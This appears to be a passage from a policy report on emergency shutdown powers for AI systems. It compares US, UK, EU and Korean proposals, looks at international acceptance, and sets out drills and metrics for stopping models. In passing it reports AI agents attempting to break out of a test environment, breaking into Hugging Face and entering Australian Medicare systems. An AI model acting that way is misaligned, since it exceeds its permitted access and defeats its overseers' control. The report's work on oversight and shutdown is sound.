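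The fines would also affect developers unevenly. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an order equals less than nine hours of revenue. For a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold, the same fine equals two weeks of revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would put similar pressure on both.

Finally, the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. The Secretary has to report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. Nonpublic information that companies submit is also exempt from freedom of information laws, so the public might not learn for a long time why a service disappeared.

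### The British amendments

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the rules that protect essential services from cyberattacks. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would add a power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it. The 11 other MPs who supported it came from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, except for one independent.

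Under Sobel's clause, the Secretary of State would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that an important computer network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister could therefore act after a break-in without waiting for deaths or blackouts. This makes the trigger better than the American one for an attack that is still spreading.

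The clause also covers preparation, which the American bill neglects. Data centres would have to install whatever equipment they need to comply, set up a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

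ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the amendment. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it can't halt a threat on its own soil. He says the power would help if someone used British data centres for cyberattacks, or if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing a dangerous superintelligent AI in the country. The power fits the first case much better. The clause applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, and a system still in development usually isn't available to either group. A test like OpenAI's would probably fall outside the clause too.

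The right to go to court is also narrow. A company could ask the High Court to vary or cancel the government's action, or to award compensation, but the clause grants this right only when officials enforce the rules themselves, for example by closing premises or switching off machines. The clause does not mention companies that obeyed the original order, which would presumably have to rely on ordinary judicial review. It could therefore leave a company that cooperates worse off than one that resists.

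Shutting down a whole data centre is a crude measure, since the building may also hold hospital records and payment systems. It would not stop copies of the AI system running abroad. Sobel told MPs that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), so a British order could reach many machines. But a developer with spare capacity in another country could keep serving British users from there.

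#### The House of Lords and the government's answer

Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed Sobel's proposal. The Commons debated the proposal on 16 June and passed the bill the same day. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records that the Lords began examining the bill in committee on 1 September. Sobel's clause was apparently not in the bill by then, since Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, went on to propose emergency powers of the same kind. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it damages national infrastructure.

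Clement-Jones also proposed a different kind of power in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would set safety standards for some of the most capable systems and inspect those systems. If a system failed to meet the standards, the institute could make the provider suspend or restrict it. The system's capabilities would have to pose a material risk to the networks behind essential services, but the institute would not have to wait for an incident. This power suits dangers that testers find in advance, but it is less useful against a new danger for which the institute has not yet written a standard.

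The government has not accepted a kill switch, but its own amendments would let ministers stop some uses of AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister in charge of the bill in the Lords, proposed a power to order essential services and their suppliers to stop using a product that threatens national security. The wording covers goods and services in general, so it could presumably include an AI model. The power would apply even if the vendor were based abroad. A minister could not switch off a model in a Virginia data centre, but could order a British electricity company to disconnect from it, which might be enough if the danger were to the power grid.

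This power has more safeguards than Sobel's. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the minister must give reasons, consult the customer and the vendor where practicable, publish a notice and report on the use of the power every year. National security exceptions weaken several of these duties, and the minister could forbid the recipient to reveal that the order exists. Secrecy might help while an attacker is active, but if it lasted, it would keep other customers from learning that the product is dangerous.

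### Powers in Europe and South Korea

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where it considers this necessary and appropriate. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, equal to 30 days of the maximum American fine.

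The Commission's power suits a considered withdrawal better than an emergency. The Commission may first evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Act does not set a timetable in hours. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act also lets national authorities order a withdrawal, with at most 15 working days to comply. Three weeks is reasonable for withdrawing a biased recruitment tool, but it is too long when an agent is breaking into other companies' computers.

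South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a breach of the Act that an investigation has found. The fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), a small sum for a large developer.

The table compares these powers.

| Power | Who orders | On what evidence | Against whom | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
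| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | US Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Large operators of AI systems | The same Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| Sobel's clause (proposed) | UK Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Data centres and the AI systems they run | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court if officials enforce the rules themselves |
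| Clement-Jones's standards clause (proposed) | UK AI Security Institute | The system fails a safety standard and poses a material risk | Providers and operators of advanced systems | An appeal, with details left to regulations |
| Lloyd's amendment (proposed) | UK Secretary of State | A risk to national security makes the order necessary | Essential services and their suppliers | Notice and annual report, with exceptions |
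| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (law) | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Model providers | EU courts |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (law) | Science minister | An investigation has found a breach | AI companies | Korean courts |

### Arguments for and against the power

The basic argument for Lieu's US bill, which he calls "a common sense idea", is that a company bears only part of the harm its system might do, while a government has reason to consider everyone's losses. A government can also compel cloud companies to stop running a system when they would not listen to its developer, though the bill would not cover copies that companies run for their own use.

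The most serious objection is that a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. The June order showed how hard it is to rule this out when officials do not publish their evidence and have quarrelled with the company before. Supporters can reply that the order was issued without a kill switch law, and that the bill at least lists the incidents that justify an order, requires a proportionate response and lets the company go to court. The bill would probably not have authorised the June withdrawal, because nobody had shown that the jailbreak led to any harm. But this reply is only partly convincing, because the bill would not stop a future administration from ignoring the new power and using export controls again.

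A legal requirement might also make people careless. Once a developer has the switch that the law requires, its customers and regulators may assume that the system is safe, and other developers may do no more than the minimum. Governor Newsom made a similar objection to California's bill in 2024. The objection is strongest against a law that requires only that a switch exist. Sobel's exercises would produce evidence of whether the switch works, and a failed exercise would make people less complacent. The American bill doesn't require exercises, so the objection applies to it more strongly.

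Some critics fear that a mandatory switch would become a target for attackers, and NVIDIA has made this argument about switches inside chips. The risk depends largely on who operates the switch. Under the American bill, the government only sends an order, and the company's staff carry it out using controls that the company needs anyway. An attacker would have to forge a signed order or break into the company. Sobel's clause carries more risk, because it would create a channel from a minister to many data centres at once. An attacker who took over that channel could try to shut down much of the country's computing. The channel should therefore carry only messages, and staff at each site should check an order before acting on it. This delays the shutdown by some minutes and gives the operator a chance to refuse.

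Officials may also know too little to judge an AI emergency. In June, government experts took almost two weeks to satisfy themselves about the new safeguards on Fable 5. A minister with an hour to decide will depend on whoever calls, possibly a competitor or an investor. More technical staff would help, but no government can prepare for every fault in every model. A better answer is to require less certainty for a short stop than for a long one.

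Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that a British kill switch solves only half the problem, because foreign governments and companies could still cut off the services Britain depends on. He has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is correct.

### Safeguards that do not cost time

Most of these objections are about what happens after a government orders a stop, so most of the safeguards can also come after the order, as they do in the rule below.

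| | AI Kill Switch Act | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| First report from the company | Within 15 days | Within 24 hours of harm or loss of control outside a test environment, with details to follow |
| Evidence for an order | An incident has occurred | Credible evidence of imminent severe harm for a 72-hour stop; more for a longer one |
| Choice of measure | Proportionate | The narrowest that is likely to work, with a written reason for rejecting milder ones |
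| Time to comply | No fixed deadline | Stated in the order, separately for each place where copies run |
| First review | The Secretary who gave the order | A judge, within 72 hours |
| If nobody reviews it in time | The order continues | The order lapses |
| Who may challenge it | The company | The company and customers who depend on the system |
| Public explanation | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Summary within seven days, leaving out only what would help an attacker |
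| End of the order | Not specified | Conditions for restarting, stated in the order or within 72 hours |

The 72-hour stop gives officials a way to act while they are still unsure. In the earlier example, a full stop cost $50 million and prevented $800 million of harm if the alarm was true. If there is a 5 percent chance that the alarm is true, stopping until further notice prevents an expected $40 million of harm, which is less than it costs. Suppose instead that a 72-hour stop costs $8 million and investigators can find out the truth in that time. The stop continues, at a further cost of $42 million, only if the alarm is true. The expected cost is then

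8 + 0.05 × 42 = $10.1 million,

and the expected benefit is still $40 million. The short stop is well worth it. The advantage shrinks if the investigation takes two weeks, as it did in June, so the company and the government should agree in advance on how to share evidence and who will examine it.

British ministers have proposed a similar arrangement for regulations that name the organisations the new national security directions can apply to. Parliament would normally have to approve these regulations first. In an emergency, a minister could bring them into force at once, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The government could therefore act without delay but would have to defend its decision soon afterwards.

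The proposal also shows two ways an expiry date can fail. The 28 days do not include periods when either House is adjourned for more than four days, so regulations made at the start of a six-week recess could last ten weeks. The government may also make new regulations when the old ones lapse. Judges can sit during a recess, which is one reason to use a court for the first review of a stop. The law should also forbid a second 72-hour order based on the same evidence, because a government could otherwise keep a model offline indefinitely by renewing the order.

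If an order lapses because the judge is ill or the government's lawyers miss the deadline, a dangerous system could come back. The American bill avoids this by treating silence as a refusal of the company's request, but that gives an official who wrongly ordered a stop no reason to hurry. A duty judge, which many courts already have for urgent cases, would make a missed deadline unlikely. The company could also keep the system off after the order lapsed, and it would take a considerable legal risk by restarting it after such a warning.

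Secret evidence is harder to deal with, because a company cannot answer evidence it is not allowed to see. A government may, for example, have learned of a danger from a spy. Another Clement-Jones amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), offers a partial solution for appeals against fines under the British bill. A tribunal would reconsider the merits of the decision, not just whether officials had followed the procedure. Part of the hearing could take place without the company, with an appointed representative to argue for its interests. Such a representative cannot easily ask the company's engineers whether the secret evidence makes technical sense, so the court would also need an independent expert with security clearance.

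The exclusion for testing needs only a small change, so that it ends when the effects leave the test environment. Within that environment, a law should not treat every bad result as an emergency, or developers will test less and hide what they find. With this change, the agents' attempts to break out would have been left to OpenAI to handle, and the break-in at Hugging Face would have counted as an incident from the first hour. An emergency power would still not have helped unless the company noticed the break-in.

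The law should also prevent the government from avoiding these safeguards by using other powers. Congress could require any order to withdraw an AI model for safety reasons to follow the new procedure, and bar the use of export controls as a substitute. The President's advisers would probably object that this limits their ability to respond to a real espionage case. An exception for orders aimed at named foreign users would address most of that concern, since export controls are usually meant to keep technology from particular people and countries. The exception should not cover an order that a company can obey only by switching the model off for everyone.

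## Winning acceptance from foreign governments and dependent customers

Judges, deadlines and public notices mainly protect people in the country that issues a shutdown order. A hospital in Lyon that uses an American model has no say in American elections and may have no right to challenge the order in an American court. It may worry that the US government could also use a mechanism designed to halt a runaway system as leverage in a tariff dispute.

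Whoever holds the shutdown switch can benefit from it without using it. If a cut-off would badly hurt a country's hospitals and banks, hinting at one may be enough to pressure that country. Customers who realise this can refuse the system, demand copies that nobody else can stop, or build their own. Suppose a stop order reaches 95 percent of a model's use, at home and abroad alike, and 40 percent of that use is abroad. If a quarter of the foreign use moves to private copies whose owners would ignore the order, coverage falls to 85.5 percent of total use.

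### How other countries took the June order

Before June 2026, few European executives had planned for the United States cutting off access. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the idea seriously.

Politicians reacted within days. *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* (Jones, 2026) reports that the European Commission called the order further evidence that the EU needs technological autonomy. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists both the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right party leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among those calling for AI sovereignty. At the G7 summit that week, French President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist",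 according to the Grenada Chronicle.

*Dependence Day?*, a note published by the French AI and Digital Council on 15 June 2026, describes the order as the "kill switch" made real. It treats the order as part of a pattern that includes the case of a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

US allies got no special treatment. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption from the order and was told there was "zero chance". Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency. After the order, EU officials had to take up access with the White House, because Anthropic could no longer decide it.

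Actual changes are harder to find than calls for change. The French Council wants public bodies to favour European suppliers. It also wants rules that make it easier to switch providers, and a share of publicly funded computing reserved for European models. Most of this would take years, whereas Fable 5 was back within three weeks. In a survey that Birchall cites, 46 percent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 percent said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty. Another survey, reported by ITPro, found 74 percent of respondents worried about losing access to services. The companies behind the surveys, CUDO Compute and Proton, sell services that compete with those of large American technology companies, so the figures may overstate the concern.

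Warner says there is no ready alternative to the American models. If he is right, most European customers will complain but stay, and the order has reduced coverage only slightly so far. Coverage would fall more later, when a European or open-weight model is good enough to switch to.

### China and the Nvidia chips

Even a suspected shutdown mechanism can cause trouble with a foreign government. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

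Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a post on 5 August that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He had no objection to features like a phone's remote wipe, because they are optional and the owner controls them. That distinction explains much of the dispute, since buyers rarely object to a switch they control.

Both sides had other motives. Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China, and the Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Later that August, the press reported that Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips while they tried to develop their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not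 mention kill switches, so fear of them is at most part of the explanation. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect any new American restrictions to push Chinese firms further towards self-sufficiency.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, was the proposal that alarmed the regulator. The original bill would require advanced chips to verify their location before export and have the Commerce Department study whether to add other controls. It would not require a kill switch, but a foreign buyer has to consider what the study might recommend and what a later Congress might add once the first control is in place.

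The bill apparently had not become law by November 2026, since reports on that month's new chip rules don't mention a compulsory location check. Those rules, issued on 16 November, restrict Chinese customers' access to advanced chips rented in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The rules give Washington some of the power that Beijing feared from a hidden circuit, because the company that owns a rented chip can close the customer's account.

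### A military customer at home

The Pentagon had the same fear about an American supplier. Officials worried that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation the company disapproved of. The government no longer claims that Anthropic can do this on classified networks.

The Pentagon kept removing Claude anyway. It still depended on Anthropic for new versions and repairs, and a supplier can withhold the next model even if it can't switch off the current one. Proving that there is no switch may therefore do little to reassure a customer who distrusts the supplier for other reasons.

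### Giving the switch to someone local

A foreign government might accept a shutdown mechanism if a company or regulator in its own country controlled it. To have that control, a local company would have to hold the weights, run the copies and be legally free to refuse a foreign order. A local data centre is not enough. The French Council says hosting on French soil may help in negotiations with the US authorities but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

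Local control can mean that the local holder can stop the copies without the developer, or that the local holder can veto the developer's decision to stop them. The first arrangement makes a needed stop more likely because either party can act, so a French regulator can stop the copies when it is night in Washington. But it doesn't reassure customers who fear that the developer will shut down their systems. Those customers will want the veto, which can block a needed stop.

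Suppose ten countries each have a tenth of a model's copies and can veto stopping those copies, and each would agree to a justified stop 90 percent of the time. On average, 90 percent of the copies would stop, but if the countries decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Local vetoes are reasonable to grant in exchange for acceptance when the danger is spread evenly across users, but not when attackers could do all the harm from a single country that refuses.

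### Requiring several governments to agree

To keep any one government from acting alone, engineers can also split a signing key among three governments so that a valid order requires two or all three of them.

Suppose that when a stop is justified, each government is reachable and willing to support it 90 percent of the time, and that each would wrongly support a coercive stop 20 percent of the time, perhaps as a favour to an ally. If the governments decide independently, the results are as follows.

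| Governments that must agree | Justified stop succeeds | Coercive stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 49% |
| Any two | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% |

The middle row comes from adding the case in which all three agree to the three cases in which exactly two do: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. Requiring two to agree blocks less than 3 percent of justified stops and prevents most of the coercive ones. Requiring all three blocks more than a quarter of justified stops, which is a large share for a mechanism meant for emergencies.

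Real governments don't decide independently. If three allies rely on the same intelligence and always give the same answer, a justified stop succeeds 90 percent of the time under every rule, and requiring more signatures only adds delay. If two of the three are rivals, one may refuse because the other has agreed. A government that expects the other two to side against it will not join.

Speed is another weakness, because an order that needs two governments has to wait for the slower one. Washington is also unlikely to ask Brussels for permission to halt a dangerous system in Virginia. A more realistic rule would let any one government order a short stop, perhaps 72 hours, and require a second government's consent to keep foreign customers cut off for longer. Under that rule, the June order would probably have lapsed abroad after three days unless Washington had shown an ally its evidence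 and persuaded it to consent. A hostile government could still do considerable damage in 72 hours.

Leases create the opposite problem, because a government can stop a leased system by doing nothing. If two of the three governments must sign each monthly renewal and each is available 90 percent of the time, a renewal fails 2.8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is then about 29 percent (1 − 0.972¹²). Customers who fear coercion will probably dislike leases even more than a shutdown switch, because the government responsible can blame the shutdown on a missed deadline. Long grace periods would make accidental shutdowns less likely, but they would also delay necessary ones.

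The same problem affects controls built into chips. Axios reports that CNAS thinks countries would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips include its proposed operating licence. A country that fears the licence has a strong reason to make chips without one. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chipmaking, though he has a political interest in saying so. If he is right, there is some time to negotiate.

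### Limits in contracts and treaties

A contract with the developer does little to protect foreign customers from the developer's government. A promise of uninterrupted service would not have kept Fable 5 running abroad in June, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it gave foreigners access without a licence.

Contracts are more useful for limiting what the developer does on its own initiative. A developer could promise to withdraw a model only for a fault or a legal order, and never because of a dispute over price or policy. This would not slow a safety stop if the contract let the developer act first and argue about the reason afterwards. Such a promise would not have settled the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses and the Pentagon wanted no such limits.

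Only an agreement between governments can limit what governments do. A treaty could allow a country to cut off foreign users for listed dangers and forbid it to do so in trade disputes. A clear list might speed up a justified stop, since officials would spend less time arguing about whether they had the power. Digital Watch notes that too weak a standard for suspending a model makes access unpredictable, while too strict a standard leaves dangerous systems available for too long. Since no list covers every danger, one answer is to allow a short stop for unlisted ones.

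If the United States shut down a service in breach of such a treaty, no court could force it to restore the service, so the main penalty would be a loss of trust. That would matter to a country whose companies want foreign customers. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers and says its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa has grown more than ninefold in a year.

### Publishing every use

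A public log would record who ordered each stop, when, why, how widely it applied and when it ended. Governments and customers abroad could then check whether Washington uses the power only for safety. If each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, and several countries keep copies, nobody can delete or rewrite an entry without being detected.

The log does not slow a shutdown, because the entry can be written afterwards. It might make an official hesitate, but presumably less than a rule requiring a second signature. Details that would help an attacker can be withheld until the fault is repaired, though governments will be tempted to withhold them for longer.

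A log of when the switch is used can't record a threat to use it. If an American official hints to a foreign minister that the ministry's AI system might stop working, nobody has used the switch, so there is nothing to publish. The log is therefore much better at exposing false stops than at preventing coercion.

### Proving what a chip control can do

A chip buyer may accept a control that verifiably does one thing and nothing else. A location check, for example, can be fairly simple and does not require the power to turn the chip off. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

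The buyer still has to believe that the chip contains no other control. The manufacturer could publish the design of the relevant circuits and let independent laboratories cut open chips chosen at random. But a modern chip has tens of billions of transistors, and no inspection can rule out a hidden function. The inspectors would also see trade secrets. A buyer that wants a reason to refuse can keep demanding more tests. Nvidia faced this problem in 2025, when it could deny that its chips had a kill switch but had no simple way to prove that they didn't.

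Software is easier to check and remove. In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional service that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location. Customers install it themselves, and Nvidia planned to publish the code that runs on their machines. This should reassure honest buyers, but smugglers will not install the software.

How much these limits interfere with a stop depends on what they rule out. If a chip verifiably cannot be switched off remotely, no chip-level stop is possible. This is a small loss for an ordinary commercial model, because other controls are faster and more precise, but a serious one when a stolen model is running on machines whose owner won't cooperate.

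### A fallback beyond the holder's reach

In June, most customers could fall back on older Claude models, but a government that wanted to cut them off could have sent a second letter covering those models too. A customer who fears coercion needs a fallback that the foreign government cannot reach, such as an open-weight model on its own servers or a service from a developer in another country.

A guaranteed fallback reduces the harm from a cut-off, which makes threatening one less useful. It also makes a justified stop easier to accept and adds no delay in an emergency. The exception is a fallback with the same fault as the system being stopped, because guaranteeing it would let the danger continue.

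Judging by the survey on cost and sovereignty, many customers won't pay for a fallback themselves, so a government that wants others to tolerate its shutdown switch could help pay for one. For example, it could let a trusted ally hold the weights of an older model for use during any shutdown. Each extra copy increases the risk of theft, so the model should be one whose theft would do limited harm.

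A tested fallback for essential services seems the best place to start. Complete independence from American technology would cost far more, and Warner advises European companies to seek control over "key leverage points" instead of trying to replace all of it.

### What the US–China incident channel has produced

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI emergencies, after an unpromising start. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". But the two countries agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of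 nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

There have been few public developments since. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives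 27 November as the date of the next round. No account of its results has been found.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding does not cover how to halt an AI system.

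None of these announcements gives either country a way to request, order or confirm a stop. An alert could still help, because the country that receives it can disconnect the systems under attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for an alert could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days for such reports, so Washington might have nothing to pass on until the attack was over.

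Countries sometimes need a shutdown mechanism that someone else controls. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia could disconnect its own service but could not halt the model.

The US–China channel could be extended to give each government the right to request a stop in such cases. The government that sees the damage would send the other the times and network addresses involved. The other would check whether the system runs on its territory, halt it with its own controls if it does, and reply within a few hours. Neither country would be able to shut down the other's machines itself, so this arrangement should be easier to accept than shared control.

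Governments could still abuse such requests. One could falsely report an attack to interrupt a rival's research, or ask questions to find out which models run where. If a country's own intelligence service had launched the agent, that country would probably deny everything. Even so, a prompt answer could reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, a danger that Christopher LaRoche raises in an article cited by EconoTimes.

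## Drills, measurement and restart

Until someone tries a shutdown mechanism, customers, foreign governments and even the company that built it can only trust that it works. An assessor, who may be an auditor, a regulator or a large customer's engineer, should ask for measurements from drills and real shutdowns. These should cover the restart too, because people are slower to stop a system when they doubt it will restart.

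### What to measure

Six measures cover the chain from the first alarm to the return of normal service. A company can flatter itself on any of them.

| Measure | Definition | How a company can flatter itself |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to decision | From the first alarm to a recorded decision to stop or not to stop | Starting the clock when a manager first hears about it |
| Time from order to last copy stopped | From the order until no copy runs and no queued job goes out | Reporting the time for an average copy |
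| Share of copies stopped | Copies stopped by a stated time, divided by all copies that should have stopped | Counting only the copies in the inventory |
| Harm caused by the stop | Losses and injuries that result from the interruption | Counting only the developer's lost revenue |
| False stops | Stops for which a later review finds no danger, per month and as a share of all stops | Recording a false stop as maintenance |
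| Time to restart | From the order until normal service returns, with a separate time for the fallback | Counting a partial return as a full one |

The average time to stop doesn't show how long the slowest copies kept running, and those copies matter most. Suppose an engineer orders 1,000 copies to stop. Of these, 950 stop after two minutes, another 40 after ten minutes, and the last ten after three hours because nobody had listed them. The average copy runs for about four minutes after the order, but the last ten, 1 percent of the total, account for 44 percent of all that running time. The version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July 2026 was a copy of this kind.

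The time from alarm to decision can be short only because the alarm came late. The assessor should therefore also find out when the faulty behaviour began, which is usually possible from the logs afterwards. Some faults have early warning signs. In one experiment that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged 94.7 percent of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

False stops are easier to tolerate when somebody has measured how much disruption they cause. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A company that reports no false stops deserves some suspicion, since its staff may be dismissing alarms they should act on.

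### A ladder of tests

No single test covers all six measures at an acceptable risk, so companies need several.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | How it can do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise, in which staff talk through an invented emergency | Whether people know who decides and whom to call | Whether any control works | Managers may mistake a good discussion for a working switch |
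| Stopping one account | Whether one agent loses its access and its queued jobs wait | Whether the controls cope with thousands of copies | One customer's jobs stay half done |
| Stopping one region | Whether copies stay off or the repair software brings them back | Whether other regions and other companies' clouds would stop | Diverted users overload the remaining regions |
| Switching to the fallback | Whether customers can keep working, and how much more slowly | Whether the fallback would last for days | The fallback makes mistakes, or the switch back fails |
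| Unannounced full rehearsal | Whether the whole chain works, including the decision | How people behave when the danger is real | Customers suffer all the disruption of a real stop |

Companies should run these tests in order, because each one can uncover faults that would make the next one dangerous. Before the regional test, engineers need to calculate whether the other regions can handle the extra load. Suppose three equal regions each run at 70 percent of capacity. If engineers stop one and its users move to the other two, the load on each rises to 105 percent and they may fail. If each region started at 60 percent, the load would rise to 90 percent, which is within capacity. Engineers could refuse the diverted requests, as they would in a real stop, but then customers would lose service.

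A fallback test should run through a busy period and last long enough for staff to tire and a backlog to build up. A receptionist who can run a dental clinic's calendar by hand for 20 quiet minutes may not manage it for a whole Monday.

A small control team should choose the time of a full rehearsal, warn essential customers such as hospitals but not the responders, and be ready to cancel if the rehearsal causes harm or a real alarm comes in. If even a short interruption could kill someone, the company should rehearse on a duplicate system that handles recorded requests.

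Other companies have to take part too, since they control some of the switches. The exercises in Sobel's British amendment, published by UK Parliament, would involve only data centres. Perez proposes a broader plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every party whose help a stop requires. He cites the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. That effort relied on a voluntary coalition, and one participant recalled that it couldn't force members to do anything because they would have quit. A party that volunteers for a drill may still refuse to help when a real stop would cost it money.

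The rehearsal should also check what customers hear. In 2013 smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them it had, and about 13 people climbed out onto the track. Ten years later about 100 passengers left a train at Clapham Common in a similar way, and investigators suspected that London Underground had not applied the lessons of Holland Park. An assessor should ask what problems earlier drills found and whether anyone fixed them.

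### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company reports 30 drills without a failure. If each stop fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. The table gives the exact values.

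| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A mechanism that fails almost one time in ten could therefore still pass 30 drills in a row. The true failure rate may be much lower, but 30 drills are too few to show that. If one of the 30 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 15 percent.

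The formula assumes that the drills are comparable and independent. A single command that stops 200 accounts is one trial, because one mistake in the command would affect them all. Thirty drills run by the same engineer in one week provide less evidence than 30 independent drills, since they all depend on her knowledge and that week's software. A company that runs a drill every month needs two and a half years to reach 30, and by then it will probably have replaced the model and some of the staff.

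Only automated tests of narrow stops are likely to be run 300 times. A company could do this in ten months by halting a dummy account every day. It can also test each step of the chain separately. If the steps fail independently and each passes all 30 of its tests, the bound for the whole chain is the same as after 30 clean full rehearsals. In practice, one fault can break several steps at once, and only a test of the whole chain would reveal it.

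### Why a real emergency is harder

Most drills happen at times that suit the staff. A working week covers 40 of its 168 hours, or 24 percent. Suppose a stop fails in 1 percent of attempts during working hours and 20 percent of attempts outside them, and emergencies are equally likely at any hour. The stop would then fail in about 15 percent of emergencies, but drills held only on weekday afternoons would show a failure rate of about 1 percent, however many were run.

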